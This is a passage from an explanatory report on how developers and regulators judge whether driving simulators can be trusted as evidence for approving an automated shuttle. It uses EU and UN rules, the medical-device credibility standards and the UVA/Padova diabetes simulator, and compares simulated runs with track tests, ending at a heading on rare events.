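| The 50 million km were new to the software | Engineers reran failed scenarios until the shuttle passed | Fresh scenarios from a separate team |
| Sensors, brakes and delays match the simulator | A shuttle has worn brakes | Measurements on every vehicle and regular inspections |
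| The shuttle stops safely when conditions leave the operating domain | Rain starts halfway along a route | Tests of rain detection and of the stop that follows |
| Software, routes and traffic do not change in ways that affect safety | The town reroutes lorries past the school | A review after every change, with new tests where needed |

The factor of 16 is the margin between the simulated bound and the target, rounded down, and was not measured. Judging whether the simulator stays within that margin means judging its credibility, or whether trust in its results is justified for this use.

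If the developer cannot justify the factor, Parker suggests choosing a related purpose that is easier to achieve. The developer could instead claim that version 3.1 stops in a shorter distance than version 3.0 in 40 listed scenarios on dry roads, and check a sample of those scenarios on a track. This would not be enough to justify carrying passengers, but it could help engineers decide which version to test next.

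## Qualifying the simulator

The shuttle's safety case assumes that the real collision rate is at most 16 times the simulated bound. Qualifying a simulator means gathering evidence for such an assumption and letting someone outside the team check it. If the check succeeds, the developer may use the simulator for certain purposes under certain conditions. For driverless vehicles, the most detailed legal text on how to do this is an annex to *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). The regulation applies to vehicles on predefined routes, so it would apply to the shuttle. The manufacturer must set out its evidence in a "simulation handbook", which the approval authority assesses.

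### Intended use, consequences and inventory

The handbook has to begin by stating what the simulator is for, and "testing the shuttle" is too vague to check. A usable statement would be that the simulator predicts where a shuttle running software version 3.1 stops when a pedestrian steps out, on the approved routes, in daylight, on dry roads and at up to 36 km/h. An assessor can then see that stopping positions have to be accurate and that tyre noise does not matter. The assessor should also ask which decision depends on the predictions and what other evidence the developer will use to make that decision.

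If a simulator's stopping distances are a metre too short, the harm depends on how the results are used. If engineers use them only to choose which brake setting to try next on the track, they lose an afternoon. If the operator relies on them to remove the attendant from the shuttle, a pedestrian could be killed. The European Commission has manufacturers rate each model by the consequences for human safety and by how much its results influence the driving system. Some models then need a full credibility assessment, some need one only if the assessor wants it, and some need none. Models that need none deserve a close look, because a developer may have put the pedestrian model among them on the grounds that pedestrians are not part of the vehicle.

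In the inventory, the developer lists every model and tool with its version, its supplier, and the data and procedure used to fit its parameters. The shuttle's list would include the brakes, tyres, camera, laser scanner, street map, weather, pedestrians, other drivers and scenario generator. The EU annex also requires evidence that the people who validate and use the simulator are trained to do so.

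One way to test an inventory is to ask the team to rerun a single simulated trip. The annex requires manufacturers to trace each output to the setup that produced it, and to be able to repeat runs exactly even when a model contains random elements. If the shuttle stops in a different place the second time, nobody can later tell whether a better result came from better software or from an unrecorded change in the simulator.

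### Code verification

Code verification looks for programming errors, and calculation verification estimates the numerical error that remains when the code is correct. Both are easiest where an exact answer exists. For example, the shuttle takes 8.33 metres to stop from 10 metres per second when it brakes at 6 metres per second squared. A simulator that moves the shuttle forward in steps of 0.1 seconds, using the speed at the start of each step, gets 8.84 metres. With steps of 0.05 seconds it gets 8.59, and with steps of 0.01 seconds 8.38. The error shrinks roughly in proportion to the step, as it should with this method. If the error had levelled off at 0.3 metres, the code would have a bug.

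A programmer who updates the speed before the position, at steps of 0.1 seconds, gets 7.84 metres. That is half a metre too short, which makes the shuttle seem safer than it is, and its motion would look normal on the screen. An assessor should therefore ask for the table of step sizes and errors as well as a statement that the tests passed. The European Commission also wants proof that the developer searched widely for combinations of inputs that make the model unstable or unrealistic.

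Exact answers are rarer for other parts of a simulator. There is no formula for how a parent with a pushchair crosses a road, or for the images from a simulator that generates its scenes with an AI model. The developer can check that these parts run as specified, but most of the evidence has to come from validation.

### Sensitivity and uncertainty

Sensitivity analysis finds the parameters that affect the result most. Let the shuttle's stopping distance be

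D = vτ + v²/(2a),

where v is its speed, τ its reaction time and a its deceleration. With the values in the table, D is 13.33 metres. The third column shows how much further the shuttle travels if one value is wrong by 10% in the unfavourable direction. The last column is the spread that results from how precisely the invented developer knows each value.

| Parameter | Value | Effect of a 10% error | Standard deviation of the value | Resulting spread in D |
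|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 10 m/s | 2.25 m | 0.1 m/s | 0.22 m |
| Reaction time | 0.5 s | 0.50 m | 0.05 s | 0.50 m |
| Deceleration | 6 m/s² | 0.93 m | 0.3 m/s² | 0.42 m |

Stopping distance is most sensitive to speed, but speed contributes least to the uncertainty because the developer knows it precisely. More measurements of the reaction time would therefore reduce the uncertainty, while a better speedometer would waste money. An assessor needs both columns and the data behind the standard deviations to see this.

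If the three errors are independent, their combined standard deviation is √(0.22² + 0.50² + 0.42²), or about 0.69 metres. The developer could then count a simulated run as a pass only if the shuttle stops at least two standard deviations, or 1.4 metres, short of the pedestrian. The European Commission similarly requires manufacturers to estimate the uncertainty in inputs, parameters and model structure, work out its effect on the results, and add safety margins where needed. They must also try to separate variation that they can only estimate, such as differences between one stop and the next, from ignorance that more measurements would reduce.

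The structure of the model is the hardest of these to quantify. The formula assumes that the brakes reach full force at once. If the real brakes take 0.2 seconds to build up to it, the shuttle travels about a metre further, which is more than the spread just calculated. Varying v, τ and a one by one would not reveal the omission, because build-up time is not among them. The annex suggests comparing different modelling approaches where possible, but this can reveal a missing effect only if at least one of the models includes it.

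### Validation, limits and change control

To validate the simulator, the developer needs to compare it with physical tests, using measures of agreement that suit the intended use. The developer should set the tolerance before seeing the results and keep the test data separate from the calibration data. The assessor can ask for dated records of both steps, and for the failed comparisons.

Under the EU annex, a manufacturer may validate separate models, the vehicle system, the sensor system, the integrated whole, or several of these. The choice affects which errors the tests can find. A test of total stopping distance can miss errors in reaction time and braking that cancel out. If the camera and the brakes are tested separately, the tests can miss a problem that appears only when hard braking tilts the camera towards the road. For a use as critical as removing the attendant, I would want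 tests of both the separate parts and the integrated whole.

The assessment defines what the European Commission calls an envelope, the range of conditions in which the simulator may support the approval. For the shuttle, it might cover dry roads, speeds up to 36 km/h and pedestrians walking at up to 5 km/h, the speed at which pedestrian dummies cross in the regulation's minimum track tests. A child who runs out at 4 metres per second is moving at 14 km/h, so a developer who validated the simulator only against those tests would have no direct evidence that it is accurate for that child. The authority can request additional scenarios and would be wise to do so here.

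Under the annex, the validation scenarios should also be enough to ensure that the simulator performs the same way outside them. No finite set of tests can guarantee this. A practical safeguard is to make the simulator reject or flag any run outside the envelope, which the assessor can test by requesting a run on ice.

Change control keeps the qualification up to date. If the operator fits a new camera, the simulator's camera model is no longer validated, but the brake tests may still apply. The developer therefore needs a list of the changes to the shuttle and the simulator that trigger new tests. EU manufacturers must store every version of the simulator that produced certification data, describe what changed between releases, and maintain the handbook for as long as they use the simulator. They may carry over results from earlier assessments, but an assessor should ask why each one still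 applies.

### The new United Nations rules

On 24 June 2026 the United Nations' forum for vehicle rules voted for two texts on automated driving, UN Regulation No. 185 (R185) and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26). Their technical requirements are meant to be the same, but their legal effects differ.

R185 is not yet in force. It belongs to a 1958 agreement under which countries recognise one another's vehicle approvals. Under a treaty notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026), those countries have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will be adopted and enter into force at the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* put entry into force about a month after the June vote, which does not match the treaty notice for R185.

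GTR 26 falls under a 1998 agreement whose members include countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the forum, reports in *ADS* (2026) that twelve parties voted to establish the regulation on 24 June, including China, the European Union, Japan and the United States. Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained. The vote alone does not bind manufacturers. NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, explains in *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) that each signatory is then expected to begin adopting all or part of the text into national law, or to give written reasons if it cannot. NHTSA has started to update its voluntary guidance and is taking comments until July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules.

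Manufacturers under these rules must run an audited safety management system and test the driving system virtually, on tracks and on real roads. They must also submit a safety case showing that the driving system can perform the whole driving task without unreasonable risk. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* notes that the credibility requirements apply to track and road tests as well as to simulation. This is sensible because a flat, empty track can differ from the town as much as a simulator does. A late amendment, listed in UNECE's papers for the June session, requires manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations.

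A separate guidance document will explain what evidence might satisfy these requirements, including those on simulation, without adding obligations. The forum could adopt it in March 2027 at the earliest, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). Until then, the EU annex remains the more practical text for a handbook writer. In March, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended parts of that annex and added rules for automated valet parking, but did not change the part on the credibility of simulation. The amendment is a step towards approving valet parking in unlimited numbers, but the shuttle would stay under the existing cap of 1,500 new registrations per vehicle type a year.

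### Monitoring and reporting in service

Both sets of rules continue to apply after approval. Under the UN texts, manufacturers must monitor their vehicles and report critical and significant occurrences. Under the European Commission's rules, a manufacturer must report a critical occurrence, such as a collision in which someone needs medical help, without delay. It has one month to report certain other events, including operation outside the approved domain and failure to reach a safe stop. It must also show in an annual report that performance on the road is consistent with what the authority assessed before approval. This report is a further validation test of the simulator against real traffic.

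A year without an injury collision is weak evidence that a small fleet meets its target. Ten shuttles that each drive 200 km a day cover 730,000 km in a year. Even if their true rate were 2 injury collisions per million km, twice the target, they would have a 23% chance (e^(−1.46)) of having none that year.

Near misses happen more often than collisions, so they can provide evidence sooner. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a study of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes that the European Commission presented to the UN working group. The researchers measured how well simple indicators separated crashes from normal driving. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883, meaning that it would rate a randomly chosen crash as riskier than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. Time to collision scored 0.832, and guessing would score 0.5. The shuttle's developer could compare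 how often near misses occur in the simulator and on the street, and so discover a mismatch without waiting for an injury.

### Three levels in ISO/PAS 34506

ISO/PAS 34506:2026, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), also addresses simulators for automated driving. It divides credibility into three levels: the performance of the simulation environment, its development process, and its usage. A PAS, or publicly available specification, can be published faster than a full international standard and is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding.

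The shuttle's simulator could fail at any of the three levels. Its stopping distances might be a metre out, which is a failure of performance. The distances might be right today, but if nobody recorded which brake tests the team used to fit the model, nobody can repeat the work after the next change. Or an engineer might use a simulator that is accurate and well documented for dry roads to approve a route in November, when the roads may be wet. The EU annex covers similar topics under different headings. Accuracy belongs to the first level, release management and the origin of the data to the second, and the users' training and the envelope to the third.

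Good results at one level do not make up for a failure at another. In the November example, an assessor who looked only at track comparisons would find nothing wrong.

### Scaling the evidence to the decision

In 2018 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a standard for deciding how much evidence is enough for medical devices, V&V 40, *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation*. The user first states the question that the model will help answer and the model's context of use, which is its exact role in answering that question. The user then rates the risk of relying on the model. This risk combines model influence (the weight given to the model compared with other evidence) and decision consequence (how bad the outcome would be if the decision were wrong).

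The standard lists 13 credibility factors, such as numerical error, the quality of the comparison tests and how relevant those tests are to the context of use. For each factor, the user sets a goal in proportion to the risk. *Assessing Computational Model Credibility Using a Risk-Based Framework* (Morrison, Hariharan and colleagues, 2019) applied this approach to two uses of the same computer model of a blood pump, a device that can damage blood cells, and showed that the riskier use called for more demanding validation.

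For the shuttle, the developer can reduce model influence without changing the simulator. If simulation alone decides whether to remove the attendant, the simulator's influence is high and so are its goals. If the developer first stages the 40 most dangerous scenarios on a track and then runs the shuttle for six months with an attendant, the simulator contributes less to the decision and its goals can be lower. The consequence of a wrong decision is the same in both cases. The EU annex uses nearly the same two ratings, but mainly to decide which models need an assessment, whereas V&V 40 uses them to set the depth of each part of the assessment.

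The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) built on the standard in its 2023 guidance *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*. The FDA asks manufacturers to judge whether their planned evidence would be adequate before they collect it, and again afterwards. The first judgement makes it harder to relax the criteria once the results are in. The FDA also accepts more kinds of evidence, including validation against patient data from earlier studies. The guidance covers models based on physics or physiology, but not stand-alone machine-learning models. A driving simulator whose pedestrians or camera images come from a learned model would therefore need an argument that the guidance does not provide.

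### A diabetes simulator in place of animal trials

Regulators had accepted a closed-loop simulator before either document existed. People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin and have to inject it or use a pump. Too little insulin leaves their blood sugar high, and too much can make it fall so low that they lose consciousness. Researchers wanted an algorithm to read a glucose sensor and control the pump, but a bad algorithm could injure the first volunteers, so they would normally have tested it on animals before people. In 2008 the FDA accepted UVA/Padova, a simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padova, as a substitute for those animal trials.

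*In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) describes the simulator, which has 300 virtual patients, 100 each of adults, adolescents and children. Each patient is a set of parameters for the same equations, which describe how glucose and insulin move through the body. Together, the patients cover the variation that doctors observe in real ones. Other models simulate the errors of commercial glucose sensors and the discrete doses of commercial pumps. In a virtual trial, the dosing algorithm runs in a closed loop with these models.

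The FDA let the simulator replace only the animal trials that came before the first human trials of closed-loop dosing. The simulator therefore had to be at least as informative as those animal trials, which is a much weaker requirement than predicting what would happen to patients at home. Its 300 virtual patients might represent the differences between a small child and a large adult, which a few animals cannot. The consequences of an error in the simulator were also limited, because doctors would be present in the next trial to step in.

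Human trials still had to show that the treatment worked. Kovatchev, Cobelli and colleagues reported the first multinational study in 2010, in which 20 adults each spent two 22-hour stays in hospital. During one stay they chose their insulin doses under a doctor's supervision, and during the other an algorithm designed entirely in simulation controlled the pump for 14.5 hours. There were 5 episodes of low blood sugar at night with the algorithm, compared with 23 without it. Design, testing and regulatory approval had taken less than six months, whereas the researchers would have expected animal trials to take years.

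Evidence from daily life came much later. Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues (2019) followed 168 patients in *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*. The share of time spent in the target glucose range rose from 61% to 71% with the closed-loop system and stayed at 59% in the control group. One patient using the system developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous result of too little insulin, after the tubing that delivers insulin under the skin failed. A simulator of glucose metabolism can produce that event only if its developers have included tubing failures.

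The simulator itself also changed. In *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*, Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues (2014) presented a new version that had been submitted to the FDA in 2013. It improved the equations for low blood sugar, where insulin's effect on glucose use is nonlinear, and described low-sugar events better than its predecessor. It also added glucagon, a hormone that raises blood sugar. Low blood sugar is the most immediate danger of an insulin overdose, so the researchers were correcting the accepted simulator where accuracy mattered a great deal for safety. In 2018 Visentin, Campos-Náñez and colleagues extended it from a single meal to a whole day, during which a patient's sensitivity to insulin varies. Passing the earlier single-meal tests had not shown that an algorithm could cope with this variation.

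The shuttle developer could copy the FDA's arrangement by using simulation to decide whether the shuttle may start driving with an attendant on board. The precedent gives much less support for going straight from simulation to carrying passengers without an attendant.

### The paperwork objection

A developer could meet many of the requirements in this section without a good simulator. The handbook could describe every version, list every training course and trace every file, even if the simulated pedestrians always wait at the kerb and real ones don't. Assessors may then spend their time checking that documents exist, which is quicker than testing whether the simulator's predictions are right.

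Parts of the rules encourage this. Under the European Commission's annex, the approval authority may not overrule the manufacturer's judgement of its team's expertise. The authority may run physical tests to check the complete simulator but does not have to. According to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative explained in March that the UN rules rely more on management systems, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks. In September the United Kingdom listed requirements in R185 that have no provisions for assessing them. GlobalAutoRegs records a proposal to change the guidance document's passage on "effective communication channels" in a manufacturer's safety management so that it concerns only whether the channels exist.

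Defenders of this approach can reply that fixed tests have a worse problem, because developers can tune their systems to pass them. If the shuttle's developer knew the 40 scenarios in the official examination, its engineers could adjust the software until it passed all 40, and the simulator until it matched them. The records also make other evidence usable. A developer who doesn't know which brake model produced the 50 million simulated km can't use a track test of model 2.4 to support those results. The EU also requires more than paperwork. Its authorities may not approve a vehicle solely on computer simulations, and they must conduct or witness a minimum set of physical tests, for which they choose the combinations of parameters themselves.

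The reply convinces me that records are necessary, but it does not show that they are sufficient. The authority could also use the witnessed tests to check the simulator's predictions. Before each test, it could ask the developer to simulate the same scenario and hand over the predicted stopping position in a sealed file. If the developer predicts a gap of 2 metres to the dummy and the shuttle stops with 1.8 metres to spare, the simulator has passed a test that nobody could tune it for. If the shuttle stops with 0.3 metres to spare, it has still avoided the dummy, but the simulator's error exceeds the 1.4-metre margin, and the developer has to explain why before anyone relies on the other simulated runs.

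## Measuring the gap between simulation and reality

A sealed prediction of one stopping position tests the simulator once. To find out how often the simulator's verdicts are wrong, the shuttle's developer has to compare many such predictions with track results, and record more than where the shuttle stopped. The developer also has to allow for chance, because repeating a test can give different results, both in the simulator and on the track.

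### Paired tests

In a paired test, engineers run the same software through the same scenario in simulation and on a track or road. They match the speed, the distance to the pedestrian dummy and the moment it starts to move, then compare the runs at four levels. The table shows one pair of runs for the invented shuttle, travelling at 10 metres per second when a dummy steps out 15.3 metres ahead.

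| Level | Simulation | Track |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor signals: laser-scanner points on the dummy | 140 | 131 |
| System behaviour: time until the software brakes | 0.5 s | 0.8 s |
| Vehicle dynamics: deceleration | 6.0 m/s² | 5.9 m/s² |
| Safety outcome | Stops 2.0 m short | Hits the dummy at 13 km/h |

Braking 0.3 seconds late carries the shuttle 3 metres further, and the simulated shuttle had only 2 metres to spare. An engineer who compared only the sensor signals would find a difference of 6%, or less than 2% if they compared only the deceleration, and in either case might still call the simulator accurate.

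The nine missing points may have caused the delay, if the software needs a minimum number of points to classify the dummy as a pedestrian. The engineers can check this by deleting nine points from the simulated scan. If the simulated shuttle then brakes late as well, they have found a discrepancy that affects braking. If it doesn't, they should look elsewhere, perhaps at the vehicle's computer, which may run more slowly than the one in the office. Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend controlled changes like this because the size of a discrepancy doesn't reliably predict its effect. Better image quality may leave the driving unchanged, while a small timing error can reverse a test result near the braking limit.

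Matching outcomes do not establish agreement at the other levels either. If the simulated shuttle brakes for a phantom echo and the real one brakes for the dummy, both stop in time, but the simulated pass is no evidence that the software can detect the dummy.

### Counting agreements and disagreements

Suppose the developer runs 200 paired scenarios, with these results:

| | Fails on the track | Passes on the track | Total |
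|---|---|---|---|
| Fails in simulation | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Passes in simulation | 9 | 171 | 180 |
| Total | 21 | 179 | 200 |

The simulator and the track agree in 183 scenarios, or 91.5%, but a program that always predicted a pass would agree in 179. The developer learns more from the 180 simulated passes, of which 9, or 5%, failed on the track. The simulator predicted only 12 of the 21 real failures, or 57%, and it also predicted 8 failures that did not occur on the track.

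These percentages are uncertain because the counts are small. If the scenarios are a random sample, the 95% confidence intervals are about 2% to 9% for false reassurance and about 34% to 78% for the share of real failures found.

The 57% also depends on how the developer chose the scenarios. Track time is expensive, so developers have a reason to use much of it on scenarios that failed in simulation. Suppose the 200 scenarios came from a batch of 10,000, of which 100 failed in simulation, and the developer drew 20 of the failures and 180 of the passes at random. Scaling up the track results gives an estimate of 60 real failures among the 100 simulated failures and 495 among the 9,900 simulated passes. In the whole batch, the simulator would have found only 60 of 555 real failures, or 11%. The estimate of 5% false reassurance would stay the same.

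None of these figures is a collision rate per million km, but statisticians can use paired results to bound the real failure rate under further assumptions. Lambertenghi and colleagues call for public benchmarks that report the full table and separate routine scenarios from those near the pass mark. If the dummy never came within 10 metres of the shuttle's path in 150 of the 171 shared passes, those 150 show little about whether the simulator is accurate near the pass mark.

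### The area between two distributions

A pass mark discards information, because stopping 5 centimetres short and stopping 5 metres short both count as passes. To compare the distances themselves, let F(x) be the share of runs in which the shuttle stops with a gap of at most x metres to the dummy. This is the cumulative distribution of the gap. The area metric is the area between the simulated curve and the real one:

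A = ∫ |F_sim(x) − F_real(x)| dx.

The result is in metres. If there are as many simulated runs as track runs, engineers can calculate it by sorting both sets of gaps from smallest to largest, pairing them in order and averaging the absolute differences. Suppose the gaps are 1.8, 2.0, 2.2, 2.4 and 2.6 metres in simulation and 1.4, 1.8, 2.1, 2.4 and 2.8 on the track. The differences are 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0 and 0.2, so the area is 0.18 metres. This is larger than the 0.1-metre difference between the two averages because the area metric also reflects the wider spread on the track.

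The area can be small even when the simulator is seriously wrong. Suppose the shuttle stops 2 metres short of the dummy in all 100 simulated runs and in 98 track runs, but hits it in the other two. The area is 2 × 0.02, or 0.04 metres. If the shuttle had instead stopped 2.2 metres short in every track run, the area would be five times as large, even though the difference would be harmless. The metric also doesn't compare results scenario by scenario. If the simulator predicts 1 metre for scenario A and 3 for scenario B, and the track results are 3 and 1, the area is zero. A developer therefore needs both the area metric and the verdict table, and should look separately at the smallest gaps between the shuttle and the dummy.

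### A hesitating pedestrian on a track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) paired simulated and real runs of a car turning right at a junction while a pedestrian hesitated in the road. They built a digital copy of a Californian test track and ran the open-source driving software Apollo in the simulator and in a real car. They varied when the pedestrian set off, how far the pedestrian walked before hesitating and how long the hesitation lasted. A run counted as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other.

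Of 1,294 simulated cases, 2% were unsafe. The researchers tested seven cases on the track in 23 runs, using a dummy on a motorised platform.

| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Safe, among other safe cases | 2 | 5 | 0 |

One of the five unsafe runs in the first row ended in a collision. The simulation was useful for choosing track tests, since a few hand-picked settings could easily have missed the 2% of cases that were unsafe. The track results are much weaker evidence that a simulated pass is reliable. Even if the runs were independent, one unsafe run in 15 would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true unsafe share of up to 28%, and these runs were repeats of five cases that the researchers had selected.

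Individual distances differed much more between simulation and track than the verdicts did. In one case, the car kept 5.85 metres from the pedestrian in simulation but came within 1.94 metres on the track. In another, the simulated distance was 4.78 metres, and five track runs gave distances from 3.4 to 14.4 metres. The choice of measure also mattered, because a car is longer than it is wide and the same distance between centres can mean a near miss at the side or an impact at the front. The measured distance was 2.06 metres in the run that ended in a collision, while the closest run, at 1.58 metres, had no collision.

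Some of the differences arose because the platform could not start the dummy automatically, so someone started it by hand after a countdown. To remove such errors, Fremont and colleagues simulated four track runs again, five times each, using the settings that had actually occurred. They measured the worst deviation between trajectories, counting a shift of one metre or one second as 1. The simulated cars deviated from the real one by 5.1 to 10.9 on average, and from one another by only 1.1 to 3.7. The simulated car also turned more sharply than the real one, perhaps because the simulator did not model a slight uphill slope accurately. They concluded that the simulator was not accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

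The researchers also replayed the track recordings to find out why the car failed. In the collision, the software did not detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In four of the other five unsafe runs, it switched between yielding to the pedestrian and overtaking, and in one it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. For a safety case, these causes are more useful than the distances because they show which parts of the simulation to check first.

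Setting up the scenario took about eight people half a day, and about 25 runs took another half day. At that pace, running each of the shuttle's 200 scenarios once would take eight half-days of driving, plus the set-up time.

### Simulators that disagree with one another

Comparing two simulators takes far fewer resources than comparing a simulator with reality. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) used pairs of simulators to decide which tests to run in a detailed simulation. The fast simulator in each pair gave the driving software the exact positions of obstacles or used simpler physics, and ran 1.8 to 4 times as fast as the detailed one. It could report failures that did not occur in the detailed simulator and miss failures that did.

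Sorokin and colleagues first run a sample of scenarios in both a fast and a detailed simulator, and train a classifier to predict when the two verdicts will agree. During testing, they send a scenario to the fast simulator only if the classifier predicts agreement with high confidence. Across two driving systems and three types of scenario, this method found on average 2.1 times as many failures as using the detailed simulator alone, with 31% fewer detailed simulations. They counted only failures validated in the detailed simulator, so the result shows that the search is more efficient, but not how many of these failures would happen on a track.

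*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) prioritises test cases that have the same outcome in different simulators, on the grounds that they are less likely to depend on chance. This helps when the simulators make different mistakes. But if both use the same pedestrian model, in which everyone waits at the kerb, both could pass a car that would hit someone stepping into the road. Lambertenghi and colleagues also point out that the reported benefits of combining simulators do not establish agreement with physical tests.

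### Simulators that disagree with themselves

Some simulators give different results when engineers repeat the same test. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) found significant variation in CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator, between runs with the same starting conditions and history of events. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) reports that Osikowicz and colleagues found that a third of the driving scenarios they ran in CARLA might give inconsistent results. They attributed this to unintended randomness, for instance from bugs and the rendering engine. The rate of inconsistency varies with the set-up and the definition of failure. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports 1% to 5% inconsistent tests, which the researchers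 removed from their data.

*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) adds physics calculations and concurrency to the possible causes of differences between runs. With concurrency, several programs run at once, and the order in which they exchange messages can change from run to run. The driving software can also cause differences. Fremont and colleagues used a deterministic simulator, but their five repeats still differed because of the driving software, Apollo, or its connection to the simulator.

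Missing records make such differences harder to explain. CARLA does not record how many of the requested pedestrians and vehicles it actually places in the scene (*Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables*, 2025). If the shuttle's developer asks for 30 pedestrians and gets 22, the shuttle may pass because the street was emptier than planned.

Randomness also complicates the verdict table. Suppose a scenario ends in a collision 30% of the time, both on the track and in a perfect simulator. One simulated run and one track run will then give different verdicts 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7), even though there is no gap. The developer therefore has to repeat difficult scenarios in both settings and compare how often they fail. The developer should also keep tests with inconsistent results, because the safety case must account for scenarios that sometimes end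 in a collision.

Exact repetition, which the EU rules require, helps engineers find bugs. But it can hide variation that exists on the street if the developer runs each scenario only once. It is better to control every source of randomness through a recorded seed (the number that determines the simulator's random choices) and run each scenario with many seeds.

### When the track is unrealistic

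A track also differs from the street, so an error in the track test can look like an error in the simulator. For example, the developer might use sprinklers to test how the shuttle responds when rain starts. Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall*, studied how well such artificial rain represents real rain. They set the sprinklers to drizzle and measured the size and speed of drops at 45 points in an area 2.4 metres wide and 7.2 metres long. Average rainfall varied between paths through the area, from 6.4 to 15.8 millimetres an hour.

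The researchers compared the drops with more than 10,000 one-minute samples of natural rain from Zhengzhou, China. They also compared a laser scanner's view of a dummy 20 metres away with recordings made in real rain. More realistic drops did not guarantee more realistic sensor readings. The path with the most realistic drops scored 0.69 for realism, against 0.23 to 0.49 for the others, but the scanner registered significantly more points on the dummy there than in comparable real rain. Two paths that scored only 0.43 and 0.46 came closer to the real sensor readings.

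Xia and colleagues recommend those two paths, but they ranked the paths using the scanner readings, so those readings cannot independently confirm the ranking. A simple measure of how evenly the rain fell would have led to the same two. They also studied only one facility at one setting, and did not test whether driving software would behave differently.

Developers should measure the test conditions rather than rely on nominal settings. Xia and colleagues cite calibrations at the German facility CARISSMA, where a nominal rainfall of 50 millimetres an hour produced an average of about 31. If the shuttle's developer entered 50 in the simulator and ran the track test there, the simulated rain would be about 60% heavier than the real spray. The resulting difference in sensor readings would be weak evidence about the simulator's accuracy.

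### What researchers have compared

Published work rarely covers all four levels. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues mapped, 76% try to reduce the gap, whether or not they also measure it. Sensor or perception measures appear in 107 studies and measures of driving behaviour in 96, but only 37 compare vehicle dynamics and 34 report safety or event outcomes, such as collisions. Sixty-one studies use at least two of these four kinds of measure, nine use at least three, and three use all four.

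Research has thus concentrated on making simulations more realistic and has less often checked whether they lead to the right safety verdict. But the counts do not show that the other 201 studies are inadequate, since a study of whether a laser-scanner model returns the right number of points does not need to include a collision. The three studies with all four kinds of measure did not necessarily trace an error from the sensor to the outcome, because a study can report all four without testing how one affects another. The counts also describe what researchers published, not how well the methods work. The search covered only English-language, peer-reviewed papers from 2018 onwards, so developers may have done paired tests that the map does not include.

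Outsiders also have little material to fill the gaps. Lambertenghi and colleagues found that 80% of the studies reported no public code, data or other test material. A safety case that cites such a study for a simulator's accuracy would have to rely on the published summary.

### Learned simulators and world models

A learned simulator uses a model trained on recordings to generate traffic, sensor signals or both. When the model predicts how a scene will change in response to actions, developers often call it a world model. Lambertenghi and colleagues count 41 studies that use generative methods to create or alter simulated content, including 14 that use diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators.

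These methods can produce convincing images, and 18 of the 235 studies score the realism of images or video by statistically comparing real and generated collections. A good score shows that the collections look alike overall, but not that a particular pedestrian moves plausibly or that the shuttle's software reacts as it would on the street. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that real and synthetic inputs can look similar to people yet produce different internal representations and responses in a neural network.

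The larger problem is that a learned simulator may wrongly fill the gaps in data from human drivers. Suppose the developer trains a world model on recordings from human-driven vans in the town. The drivers always slowed down near the school, and children crossed only in front of slow vans. The model could learn that children wait whenever a vehicle approaches fast. If a new version of the shuttle's software fails to slow down, the simulated children stay on the pavement and the shuttle passes the test. Every frame might look real, and the model might accurately reproduce recordings it wasn't trained on, because the drivers slowed down in those too. Recorded conversations have a similar weakness when they are used to simulate a language model's users.

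Lambertenghi and colleagues conclude that a simulator that matches recordings can still be inaccurate once the driving system leaves the recorded path. They cite the world model that Waymo announced as a reason to test new viewpoints, the reactions of other road users, consistency over time and agreement between sensors. They do not report that Waymo's model fails on any of these.

The shuttle's developer could start by checking that the simulated sensor signals agree with each other. If a parked van stands 20 metres ahead and the shuttle stops after 8.3 metres, both the camera images and the laser scan should place the van 11.7 metres away. The simulation of children near the school is harder to check. The developer would have to test the sensors and brakes by staging late braking on a track with moving dummies, and look for recordings of how children react when a vehicle does not slow down.

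## Turning simulated failures into a bound on real ones

A developer who has compared 200 scenarios in simulation and on a track knows how often the two disagree, but the shuttle's safety claim is about injury collisions on the road. If each trip is 10 km long, the target of 1 injury collision per million km allows 1 such collision per 100,000 trips. To show that the shuttle meets this target, the developer has to estimate a very small collision probability in the simulator and then allow for the difference between the simulator and the town.

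### Rare events inside the simulator

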